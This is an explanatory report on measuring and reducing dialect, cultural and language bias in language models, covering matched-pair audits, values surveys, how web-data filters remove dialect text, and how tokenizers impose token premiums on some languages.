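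Language models may show more bias when they judge two people side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate each tweet from the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, either alone or next to its counterpart. They report the gap between paired ratings as Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even when the models rated tweets separately, they rated standard English as more articulate, with d between 0.59 and 0.69. Putting the tweets side by side increased DeepSeek-V3's average d across the traits by about half. Most gaps also grew for GPT-4o mini and the main Llama model, though other versions of Llama did not show the increase consistently.

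Recruitment agents often rank candidates against one another, so an audit that submits one application at a time could miss part of the bias. Comparing matched texts directly could also overstate it. A model asked to rate the articulateness of two tweets that differ only in dialect has little else to base its ratings on, whereas real candidates also differ in experience and qualifications. The best test for a ranking agent is probably to insert matched versions of one application into otherwise realistic shortlists and compare the ranks.

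Kondapally and colleagues also averaged the size of the differences, so that differences in opposite directions did not cancel out as they would in an ordinary mean. For some traits, their Llama model gave both tweets similar ratings but assigned those ratings different probabilities, which would matter in a system that uses the model's confidence to rank people.

### Real dialect, synthetic dialect and translation

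Developers can quickly produce the thousands of sentence pairs that a large audit needs by converting standard English into dialect with rules or a language model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that, in earlier comparisons, such synthetic dialect understated the effect of real dialect. This is plausible, because a program that changes a few verbs leaves much of the sentence's vocabulary and rhythm standard. The program can also produce forms that nobody uses. An agent may therefore pass an audit on synthetic dialect and still treat people who speak the real dialect worse than other users.

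The 2026 audit therefore starts from real tweets. Its dataset, REAL-AAE, contains 17,479 triplets, each with an original tweet in AAE, a translation into standard English by Google's Gemini, and Gemini's translation of that version back into AAE. The back-translation helps address the shifts in meaning that translation introduces into every matched pair. If a translator renders an affectionate insult as a plain insult, a model is correct to label the two versions differently.

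The audit's main measure is conditional dialect group invariance, or cDGI. If y is the label that a model gives a text (positive, negative or neutral), then

cDGI = Pr( y of original = y of standard version | y of original = y of back-translation )

The vertical bar means "given that". The calculation uses only triplets in which the original and back-translated AAE versions received the same label, because if translation into standard English and back preserved the meaning, the standard version probably has that meaning too. It also uses only back-translations that native speakers of AAE judged natural, since one that had shifted into standard English could distort the comparison. A model scores 1 if its labels never depend on dialect.

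Among the six models, cDGI ranged from 0.87 for Gemma 3 to 0.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. Without the condition, simple agreement between the original and the standard version was 0.85 for Gemma and 0.47 for Llama. Between 82% and 95% of the disagreement remained after the condition was applied, so poor translation seems to explain little of it. The margin of error is about ±0.03 for cDGI, compared with ±0.006 for simple agreement, because native speakers had checked only 2,000 triplets.

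A low cDGI does not by itself prove prejudice, because a model that chose among the three labels at random would score 0.33. In 19% of triplets, Llama 3.1 70B gave the original AAE tweet and its standard version the same label but the AAE back-translation a different one, which suggests that its labels are unsteady even between two AAE versions of a tweet. DeepSeek-R1, the other low scorer, showed the same pattern. The cDGI also does not show whether AAE speakers are treated worse. To find that out, an auditor has to count how often the AAE version gets the more negative label, as with the 70 and 30 in the interview example.

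The audit also examined writing, and all six models gave standard English continuations a higher probability than AAE ones after an AAE opening. When given both continuations as a multiple-choice question, Phi-4 chose the standard one 59.9% of the time, but Gemma 3 chose the AAE one 63.4% of the time. Since the two measures can give opposite results for the same model, the one closer to how the product works is more useful to a developer. Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", triggered the strongest preference for standard English in every model, so it is a good first feature to test.

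Even real tweets cover only part of a dialect. The source collection identified African American English by using location and social networks to infer who had written each tweet. People also seldom write job applications in the style of a tweet, so a developer of a hiring agent still needs examples from applicants.

Pairs in different languages are even harder to interpret. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes a test in which models assessed the same account of a friend's mental health in English and in Chinese. In English, they judged the depression more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research had found similar differences between people. The models may therefore have adapted to a cultural difference, or they may have given Chinese speakers less help than they needed. Clinicians would have to judge which advice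 was right, because the size of the gap is consistent with both explanations.

### Western and local names, foods and places

Auditors can also test for cultural bias by checking how a model fills a gap in a sentence. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023) introduced such a test for Arabic, called CAMeL. In some cases, models suggested alcohol even though the sentence mentioned Islamic prayer. In stories, models linked Arab names with poverty and traditional life. They also recognised Western names in text more accurately than Arab ones.

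*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine Asian languages, with 19,530 names, foods, drinks, places, authors and sports clubs that native speakers labelled as local or Western. Its test sentences come from social media and have one item removed, as in "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try [gap]". The Cultural Bias Score pairs every Western item with every local one and is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the Western item a higher probability. For example, 50 Korean and 50 Western drinks make 2,500 pairs, so if the Western drink has the higher probability in 875 of them, the score is 35%.

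The score should be close to zero in sentences where only a local item fits, but it was mostly between 30% and 40% for the four models that Naous and colleagues tested. It was only slightly higher in neutral sentences, where any item would fit. If the right target for neutral sentences is 50%, as Lee and colleagues proposed for *CoCoA*, then the models often favoured local items even when the context didn't require them. Their main failing was that they hardly responded to context, which a general push towards local culture would not fix.

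The test multiplies the probabilities of a name's tokens, so names that the tokenizer breaks into many tokens tend to score lower, whatever culture they belong to. A low ranking for a local dish may therefore partly reflect how the tokenizer splits its name. Naous and colleagues found that models whose tokenizers represented a language's script better also tended to do better in that language, but this may be because those models had seen more text in it.

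They also used the same items in a strict test of invariance. Replacing a Korean dish with a Western one in a complaint about slow service should not change whether the complaint is negative, but the models' errors depended on the item. Llama and Gemma tended to read sentences with Western items as negative, while Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often read those with Asian items as positive. Developers therefore cannot assume that every model favours the West, and need to test the one they use.

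### Comparing a model's values with a country's

Another common approach gives models a survey that people have already answered. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, on subjects such as trust, happiness, national pride and the importance of God. From the answers, political scientists draw a map of countries with two axes. One runs from concern with survival to self-expression, the other from traditional to secular values. The distance between a model at (x₁, y₁) and a country at (x₂, y₂) is

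distance = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which five versions of GPT were all culturally close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a nationality in the prompt brought later versions closer to 71–81% of countries but did not remove the Western default.

This distance is a rather indirect measure of discrimination. It isn't obvious that an agent should share the average opinion of a user's country, particularly on questions such as whether homosexuality is justifiable, where agreeing with the majority could harm users in a minority. The distance is more useful for showing whose assumptions an agent is likely to start from when it gives advice about family, work or religion.

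Comparing a model's answers with those of a country's people can be misleading. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models answered for different countries, nearly all their answers fell near the middle of the scales. A country whose people also answer near the middle will then seem well represented, even though the model's answers reflect nothing specific to that country. The study therefore also measures how far a model's answers for each country differ from the global average.

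The position on the map also depends on how the researcher asks. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map study with twelve models from the United States, Europe, China and Saudi Arabia. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. They compare noise with signal for each model and question:

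noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

Each variation is a standard deviation. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Some models refused to answer. For example, one version of Llama refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every wording, so it has no position on the map. These topics separate cultures most sharply, so safety training can remove the answers the measure depends on.

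The ratio is a harsher test than it looks because it counts only differences between models as signal. If twelve models give nearly the same Western answer, the ratio rises even though the shared answer is clear. This helps to explain why the general finding held up. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including Chinese ones, fell in the self-expressive half of the map. Claims that one model is closer to Sweden and another to Canada are much weaker. Every question was in English, so the result may not hold for users who write in other languages.

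Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that changing a question's format without changing its meaning can also change models' answers. They gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often shifted the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

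They used permutation tests to judge whether such shifts were due to chance. A program pools the answers from both formats, randomly splits them into two groups 10,000 times, and counts how often the random groups differ at least as much as the original ones did. An auditor can adapt the method to matched pairs by randomly swapping the labels "dialect" and "standard" within each pair.

Indirect questioning also produced unstable results. Khan and colleagues had models compare cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. For several values, the models' preferences changed when they had to give reasons, or when the prompt called them a career coach instead of a hiring manager. Developers should therefore audit a recruitment agent with the exact instructions it will have in use.

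In one example, they retested an earlier claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently according to nationality. When they offered four answers, each favouring one of the two countries being compared, GPT-4o's choices produced a ranking. When they added a neutral fifth answer, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among the 11 countries. They conclude that the ranking was largely a product of the forced choice.

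Models may also choose "no preference" because it is clearly the acceptable answer. Hofmann and colleagues found that training can teach a model the acceptable answer to a direct question without changing its other judgements. The right audit format depends on the product. An audit should include the option "these candidates are equally good" if the agent can give that answer in use, but a forced choice is more realistic for an agent that has to produce a ranked list.

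Because so many small decisions affect the result, an auditor could find a version of the test that nearly any agent would pass. Khan and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers record their design before they see any results. A developer who does this would fix the groups, texts, instructions, answer scale and largest acceptable gap in advance, and report every version of the test they run.

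## Selecting and filtering the training text

Some of the unequal treatment that audits find begins before training, when developers decide which text the model will learn from. They download billions of web pages and run programs that discard most of them. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the filters of some widely used English collections to a sample of web text and counted the tokens that remained. A language filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens, a fuller set of rules left 13%, and removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier reduced this to 2.1%. Small disadvantages at each filtering step compound, as they do from one component of an agent to the next.

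### Crawling and language identification

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4, an English corpus built from the archive's April 2019 snapshot, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of 175,000 pages. India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably exaggerate the gap in how much text each country's writers contributed, because a newspaper in Lagos may rent a server in Virginia.

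People mostly speak their dialects rather than write them, so web crawlers collect little dialect text. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to search 12 open corpora for African American English (AAE). It found AAE in at most 0.18% of the documents in any corpus. The share was 0.007% in RedPajama and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

The next program guesses the language of each page. It often mistakes a small language for a larger related language. *CHALIS* (2026) lists this error among the most frequent in web corpora. For example, the sentence "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak. If the program has learned from more text in the larger language, it will tend to label such sentences as that language, and the smaller language's corpus shrinks.

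For many small languages, language identification programs have learned mainly from religious text, because little else is available. They may therefore recognise the language in a psalm but not in a football forum. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight popular programs in *CommonLID* and found that earlier tests, which mostly used clean text, had overestimated their accuracy on web pages for many languages. A corpus built with such programs can be small and resemble scripture, which is a poor model for everyday conversation.

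Filtering also removes text written by English speakers. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined 10.3 million websites that each had a page describing their creators. The researchers inferred the creators' countries from these descriptions and ran ten filters on another page from each site. When they removed the lowest-scoring pages, a language-identification program called CLD2 discarded pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the discarded pages were full of local names that the program did not recognise as English, and others contained a translation into a local language alongside the English. All the language-identification programs gave Asian pages the lowest scores, even after the researchers controlled for topic and length. The study included only pages that another program had already classified as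 probably English, so the researchers could not count the pages which that program had discarded.

### Blocklists

The makers of C4 then removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. The list includes "sex" and the filter ignores context, so it removes health advice along with pornography. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics.

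A model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations classified each document by variety of English to measure how much of each variety the word list removed. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in the English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% in the English associated with white Americans. One likely reason is that speakers use some of the listed words among themselves without giving offence.

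The list also changed the AAE that remained. Deas and colleagues found that omitting "is", as in "he running", was the most common AAE feature before filtering and much rarer afterwards. A model trained on the filtered text would learn an altered form of the dialect.

The list still seems to be a problem. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran it and three other filters on English web text from 2024. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The calculation leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so these figures don't show what share of all such sentences the list would remove. Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included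 many sentences on which the filters disagreed, and two readers cannot represent everyone's idea of harm. Even so, developers have good reason to read what a blocklist removes before they use it.

### Quality classifiers

The next filter, a classifier that scores pages for "quality", can remove even inoffensive text. Developers train it to distinguish text they consider good from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages most similar to the good examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the good examples included Wikipedia, books, and web pages recommended by users of the forum Reddit.

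Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They then related each school's average score to its surroundings. The score is the probability, according to the classifier, that a text is of high quality. With other factors held equal, it rose by one percentage point for each of these differences:

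- 14 points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 points more local adults with a degree
- a doubling of local house prices.

Each effect is small, but they add up. A school in a wholly urban county where half the adults have degrees is estimated to score about 11 points higher than one in a wholly rural county where a fifth do and houses cost a quarter as much. The factors in the analysis explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural schools still scored well.

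This pattern is harder to defend because the classifier's score does not measure qualities that readers value. The classifier gave similar scores to news sites that fact-checkers rated reliable and those they rated unreliable. For essays from an English examination, the set question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Among school opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points.

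Lucy and colleagues found the same dependence on subject across several classifiers. One, trained on pages recommended on Reddit, placed 31% of home inspectors' pages in its lowest-scoring tenth and 34% of software engineers' pages in its highest-scoring tenth. However, some of their results contradict the simple explanation that filters favour the privileged. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, and a country's wealth did not significantly predict its scores.

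Dialect has a more consistent effect. When Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, 13 were more likely to remove AAE than the English associated with white Americans. Another type of filter uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The CCNet pipeline trains a small model on Wikipedia in each language and keeps the pages that the model predicts well. Text in a dialect seldom used on Wikipedia will score badly, even if it is well written. According to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), perplexity filtering effectively removes minority dialects and languages with little text.

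A modest bias in the classifier does more damage when the filtering threshold is stricter. If two language varieties have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, but the second variety's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower, a threshold that keeps half the pages in the first variety keeps 38% of those in the second, about three-quarters of the first variety's rate. If the developer raises the threshold until only 2% of the first variety remains, about 0.9% of the second remains, less than half the first variety's rate.

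### Removing duplicates

Developers also remove copies, because repeated pages waste computing time and make the model more likely to memorise them. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, a program reduces each page to a short signature, designed so that pages that share many phrases usually have similar signatures. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026), which presents an open corpus and model for South African languages, uses such signatures within and across its sources.

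None of the audits above measured which groups lose text at this step, which could help or harm a group. If much of a language's web text is copies of the same scripture, removing the duplicates leaves a more varied but much smaller corpus. A poorly chosen setting might also discard local news pages because they share a template, even though the stories differ. Developers can check for this by counting the tokens in each language variety before and after the step and reading a sample of the removed text.

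### From uneven frequency to uneven answers

The effect of these losses on a model's answers is hard to trace, because most companies keep their training text secret. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used OLMo-7B, a fairly small open model whose training text anyone can search. They told it that a neighbour was, say, Japanese, and had it complete a sentence about what the neighbour probably liked to eat or was wearing. They collected 300 completions on each topic for each of 110 cultures.

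Their method, MEMOED, then checks whether the training text links each item to the culture. A document counts as a link if the item and the culture appear close together and the document is mainly about that culture rather than others. For each item and culture,

contribution score = documents linking the item to the culture / all documents containing the item

Suppose "kimono" appears in 1,000 documents, of which 400 link it to Japan and 10 to Korea. Its scores are 0.40 for Japan and 0.01 for Korea. MEMOED generally treats an item as memorised for a culture if its score there is at least 2.6 standard deviations above its average score across all the cultures for which the model named it.

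On average, memorised items accounted for only 4.1% of the answers about food and 0.8% of those about clothing. Most answers (79% for food and 91% for clothing) named items that the model gave for at least half of all cultures, such as chicken, rice or jeans. The share of memorised items varied widely between cultures. About 42% of the food answers for Mexico contained them, but none of those for Trinidad did. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised items.

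The number of memorised items from a culture rose with the number of training documents that mentioned that culture, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing (1 would mean identical rankings). Almost all the generic clothes appeared at least 1,000 times more often in the training text than the memorised ones. A model that chooses words by probability will therefore tend to name a T-shirt, whatever culture the user asks about. The model studied also transferred items from well-documented cultures to others, for instance by describing a Korean neighbour as wearing a kimono.

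Plenty of people in Trinidad wear jeans, so a generic answer isn't necessarily wrong and the 91% is not an error rate. The contrast between Mexico and Trinidad is better evidence of unequal service. The results are correlations from one model, and a larger model would probably memorise more about cultures that are rare in the training text.

Frequency is also only part of the explanation. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, asked models to pick out Arab and Western names, foods and places from the same passages in Arabic and English. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 found 95.6% of the Western places and 80.7% of the Arab ones, but in English it found nearly all of both. Models did best with Arab items that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times in a large web corpus. They did worse with very rare items and with those that appeared more than a million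 times. Many of the most frequent items are also ordinary Arabic words. The name of the dish *makloube*, for example, also means "flipped". More text about food won't remove that ambiguity, and the tokenizer contributes to it.

### Auditing each filter by group

Measuring each filter's effect on each group is the cheapest remedy, because it needs no new text. The auditor labels a sample of documents by variety, runs the filter, calculates the share of each variety that it keeps, and divides this by the share for a reference variety. The figures from Dodge and colleagues for the C4 blocklist give:

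| Variety of English | Removed | Kept | Ratio to White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 93.8% | 1.00 |
| Other | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0.99 |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 68% | 0.72 |
| African American | 42% | 58% | 0.62 |

From equally large sets of documents, the list kept 62 AAE documents for every 100 White-aligned ones, a ratio of 0.62. The ratios of successive filters multiply, so three filters with a ratio of 0.9 each would have a combined ratio of 0.73. The auditor has to test each filter on the text that the previous one let through, because two filters may remove the same pages.

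The labels are the weak point of this audit. Deas and colleagues used the same model to identify AAE, and native speakers then checked a sample of the texts it labelled as AAE. They found AAE features in only 23% to 45% of these texts, depending on the model's confidence, and the share was lowest where the model was most confident. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

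Suppose 45% of the documents labelled as AAE really were AAE. If the blocklist removed 6.2% of the mislabelled ones, the same rate as for White-aligned documents, it must have removed 86% of the genuine ones to reach 42% overall. But if it removed 70% of the mislabelled ones, perhaps because they quoted explicit lyrics, it removed only 8% of the genuine ones. Speakers of the dialect have to label a sample of both kept and removed documents to determine which estimate is closer to the truth.

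The audit may also show that a filter is not the main problem. Deas and colleagues found that documents labelled as AAE make up 0.07% of C4 with the blocklist and 0.11% without it, so dropping the list would still leave very little AAE. They conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, since transcripts of natural conversation are rare online.

### Changing the filters

If a filter has a low ratio, the developer can retrain it with different examples. If its examples of good writing came only from Wikipedia and the news, the developer could add interviews, local papers and forums in the varieties that the agent will serve. This should raise the scores of similar pages, but the developer needs to measure the result because the effects can be surprising. Two of the three filters that favoured AAE in the test by Deas and colleagues had used Wikipedia as an example of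 good text. New examples also introduce their own bias. For instance, if most of the AAE examples are song lyrics, the classifier will learn to keep lyrics.

Developers can also set a separate threshold for each variety so that the filter keeps the same share of each. This removes the gap, but only between varieties that the labelling program can recognise. It also lets in more spam when the program labels spam as dialect.

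Developers with enough computing power could even stop filtering. Mohri and colleagues trained models of many sizes on samples of web text and found that, as computing power increased, those trained on the unfiltered text eventually predicted held-out text best. They estimate that this could hold for an archive of 240 trillion tokens once training uses about 10³⁰ calculations, which is far beyond current practice. Filtering still helps when computing power is limited. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that, for German text, training several times on a small, carefully filtered set worked better than training once on a larger, less filtered one.

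These experiments don't show how either choice would affect dialect speakers. The English models had to predict educational, synthetic and already filtered text. The German filter selected for coherence, factual density and clear teaching, qualities a chat in Bavarian is unlikely to have. To find out, a developer would have to add a test on each variety.

### Collecting text with speakers

Where the web has little text in a language variety, developers have to find or create more. Speakers can supply material that filtering can't recover, such as ordinary conversation and current local knowledge. They can also tell authentic language from imitation. Native speakers judged that 51% of the texts in C4 with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

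*CommonLID*, the language-identification test described above, shows how such a project can work. More than 80 people labelled web text in 109 language varieties, often at online events run with regional research groups. Anyone who labelled at least 100 documents could become an author of the paper, and the data are available under an open licence. Before the final cleaning, the collection had about 523,000 lines. Two or more people had labelled 12.9% of these, and they disagreed on only 3.2% of those lines. More than half of the disagreements were about which kind of Arabic a line contained.

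The collection is a test set, so it improves training text only indirectly, by showing which language-identification programs fail. It also misses some of the text those programs miss, because the organisers used existing programs to find pages for the volunteers to review. Most contributors were language-technology researchers, who may not write like other people in their communities.

*MzansiText* combines existing collections, including one developed through South African national initiatives, into training text covering eleven languages. Pooling existing text is quicker than recruiting writers, but it carries over any gaps and errors in the sources.

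Working with speakers to collect text is slow and expensive, and the developer has to agree with them on payment, credit, permitted uses and the right to withdraw. Including more of a community's language without its consent would be cheaper, but Deas and colleagues warn that this can threaten people's privacy and spread caricatures of them.

### Translating and generating text

Machine translation can turn English into millions of Swahili sentences at little cost. The translated text helps the model learn vocabulary and grammar, as well as facts that are the same everywhere, but its content still reflects the customs of English speakers. Many datasets for question answering and dialogue are translated from English. Krause and Valdivia (2024), who examined 16 datasets in this field in *Exploring the Lack of Cultural Diversity in Multilingual Datasets for Conversational AI*, warn that systems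 built on such translations can be multilingual but "culturally monolithic".

Translation also adds mistakes, such as confusing raw and cooked rice in Swahili, and the model learns them as normal usage. Developers may not know that they are using translated text. The largest source of text in C4 was a site that publishes patents, and more than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require applications in a language other than English. Many of these were machine translations, some made from scanned pages that text-recognition software had already transcribed with errors.

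Text written by a language model is more flexible. A developer can request a thousand conversations about weddings in Mombasa instead of translating guides to weddings in Ohio. But this synthetic text can draw only on what the generating model has learned. In conversations about dinner in Trinidad, OLMo-7B would repeatedly mention chicken and rice, and a new model trained on those conversations would assign that generic answer an even higher probability. The problems with synthetic dialect in audits also apply to training text.

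Translated and generated text is most useful for teaching a model a language's grammar and subjects that don't depend on culture. For food, family, religion and manners, text written by speakers of the language is worth its higher price. If the budget covers only a little of it, the developer can ask speakers to correct generated conversations, and keep some of the speakers' original writing out of training to check whether the added text has helped.

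## Designing the tokenizer and the model's representation of language

A tokenizer cuts the selected text into tokens before a model learns from it, and the tokenizer's design can disadvantage a language even when the text represents that language fairly. Many developers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method adapted from file compression.

### How byte-pair encoding favours the larger language

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds its vocabulary by splitting a sample of text into single letters, counting every adjacent pair, and merging the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer has set. The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text.

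Suppose the sample contains the English words "rice" (six times), "dice" (three times) and "face" (twice), and the Swahili word *mchele*, uncooked rice, four times. The developer allows three merges:

| Merge | Times the pair occurs | "rice" | *mchele* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | r · i · c · e | m · c · h · e · l · e |
| c + e | 11 | r · i · ce | m · c · h · e · l · e |
| i + ce | 9 | r · ice | m · c · h · e · l · e |
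| r + ice | 6 | rice | m · c · h · e · l · e |

No pair of letters in *mchele* occurs more than four times, so all three merges go to English. "Rice" becomes a single token while *mchele* remains six tokens, even though the Swahili word makes up the entire Swahili part of the sample. If the sample had contained *mchele* twelve times, all three merges would have gone to Swahili.

Tokenizers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and an Amharic character takes three, so Amharic needs more merges just to form its characters.

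In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) trained tokenizers with 50,000-token vocabularies on equal amounts of European Parliament proceedings, changing only the share of French. With no French in the sample, French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as the same text in English. With 25% French, it needed 1.17 times as many. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. A language can therefore benefit greatly from a modest share of the sample, at least when the sample contains only one other language.

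### What a token premium costs

The token premium expresses this disadvantage as a ratio:

token premium = tokens in a text / tokens in its English translation

Suppose a patient sends a clinic's agent a question and some medical notes that take 6,000 tokens in the patient's language but would take 2,000 in English, a premium of 3. If the provider charges by the token, the clinic pays three times as much to process the same request. An answer with the same premium also takes about three times as long, because the model generates one token at a time. A context window (the maximum amount of text the model can consider at once) of 128,000 tokens holds only as much content as about 42,700 tokens of English, so the agent loses the patient's early remarks sooner in a long consultation.

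Tiered prices can widen the cost gap between languages. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for requests of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated a conversation in which every turn adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens and the program resends the whole history. With French needing 1.41 times as many tokens as English, the French version reached the higher price at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. From turn 29 to turn 40, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one. The simulation leaves out caching, which can let providers avoid reprocessing the same history.

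According to Serval, Petrov and colleagues introduced the term "tokenization premium" in 2023 and found premiums of up to 15. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives an even higher figure, 19, for Shan, a language of Myanmar, on the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Serval measured tokenizers in use in September 2026 on professional translations of the same news articles. Four of them gave these premiums:

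| Language | OpenAI (o200k) | Alibaba (Qwen3) | Google (Gemma 3) | Mistral (Tekken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.66 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 4.56 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.79 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.27 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

A firm that builds on another company's model can choose one whose tokenizer suits its users. For Khmer, the worst of these four tokenizers has a premium almost six times that of the best. A language's script alone does not determine its premium. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that on OpenAI's o200k, Yoruba, written in accented Latin letters, had a premium of 3.14, compared with 1.69 for Bengali, which has its own script.

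A low premium can be misleading. Some older tokenizers replace text they cannot represent with a single "unknown" token, which lowers the token count but discards the content. This probably explains why the same Shan text appears to need less than half as many tokens as English on an early multilingual model. The premium also falls if the tokenizer gets worse at English. Câmara found lower premiums for Guarani and Quechua on a tokenizer built for Portuguese and concluded that it was more efficient for them. But Portuguese had a premium of 0.64 on that tokenizer, which suggests that it breaks English into many pieces, so the lower premiums may partly reflect a higher English token count. Developers should compare the number of tokens per document as well as the premium.

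Some studies compare tokens per word instead of tokens per translated text. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) used this measure and found a premium of 1.35 for Hausa on o200k, compared with Câmara's 2.15. The texts differ, but a per-word measure also misses the extra tokens needed when a translation has more words than the English original. It is still useful for comparing tokenizers on the same text, because the word count is the same for each.

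### Larger vocabularies

The obvious remedy is to allow more merges. Somide found that the average premium for 19 African languages fell from 3.27 with Llama 3.1, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, to 2.46 with Llama 4, which has about 200,000. For Amharic and Tigrinya, which share the Ethiopic script, it fell from 9.26 to 3.24. However, Meta also trained Llama 4 on ten times as much multilingual text, so the larger vocabulary may not explain the whole reduction.

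The choice of tokens added to a vocabulary seems to matter more than their number. Cohere's Aya Expanse has 255,000 tokens and was designed to be multilingual, yet its average premium was 3.00, higher than the 2.63 of Qwen3, which has 152,000. Google's Gemma 4, with 262,000, had the lowest average. Its premium was only 2.47 for Amharic but 8.73 for N'Ko, a West African script that its vocabulary hardly covers.

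In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers with different vocabulary sizes, each on 300 megabytes of text in one of 97 languages. Languages still needed very different numbers of tokens for the same content, so unequal data is only part of the cause. The spread was not significantly smaller with the largest vocabularies than with the smallest.

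Languages also need different numbers of tokens for the same content partly because most tokenizers do not merge across spaces, which limits how far they can compress a language with many short words. The gaps narrowed when tokenizers were allowed to merge across spaces, and when each language had its own vocabulary size, estimated so that all languages would need about the same number of tokens. Some differences still remained because translations differ in length and scripts differ in how many bytes they use per character.

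A shared tokenizer has to divide its vocabulary among all its languages, so improving it for one language can make it worse for others. Serval built a French–English tokenizer the same size as Mistral's. It used 11.5% fewer tokens than Mistral's for French in the final test, but 30% more for Spanish and 38% more for German on the news articles.

### Choosing merges for the worst-served language

*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) changes the rule for choosing merges. Before each merge, the program tokenizes a small set of parallel translations and finds the language that needs the most tokens. It then picks the most frequent pair in that language's training text and merges it in every language. In effect, the method is designed to maximise the compression rate of the worst-compressed language, whereas ordinary BPE is designed to maximise the rate for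 the whole sample.

In the toy sample, "rice" starts with four tokens and *mchele* with six, so the first two merges go to Swahili and bring *mchele* down to four. If the third goes to English, "rice" ends with three tokens and *mchele* with four, instead of one and six. The whole sample then takes 49 tokens instead of 42, because two of the three merges go to a less frequent word.

On real text, Foroutan and colleagues found almost no such loss. They trained tokenizers with vocabularies of 128,000 tokens on 30 languages and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens and approaches 1 as the differences grow. The coefficient fell from 0.064 with ordinary BPE to 0.007, while the average stayed at about 36 tokens per line of text.

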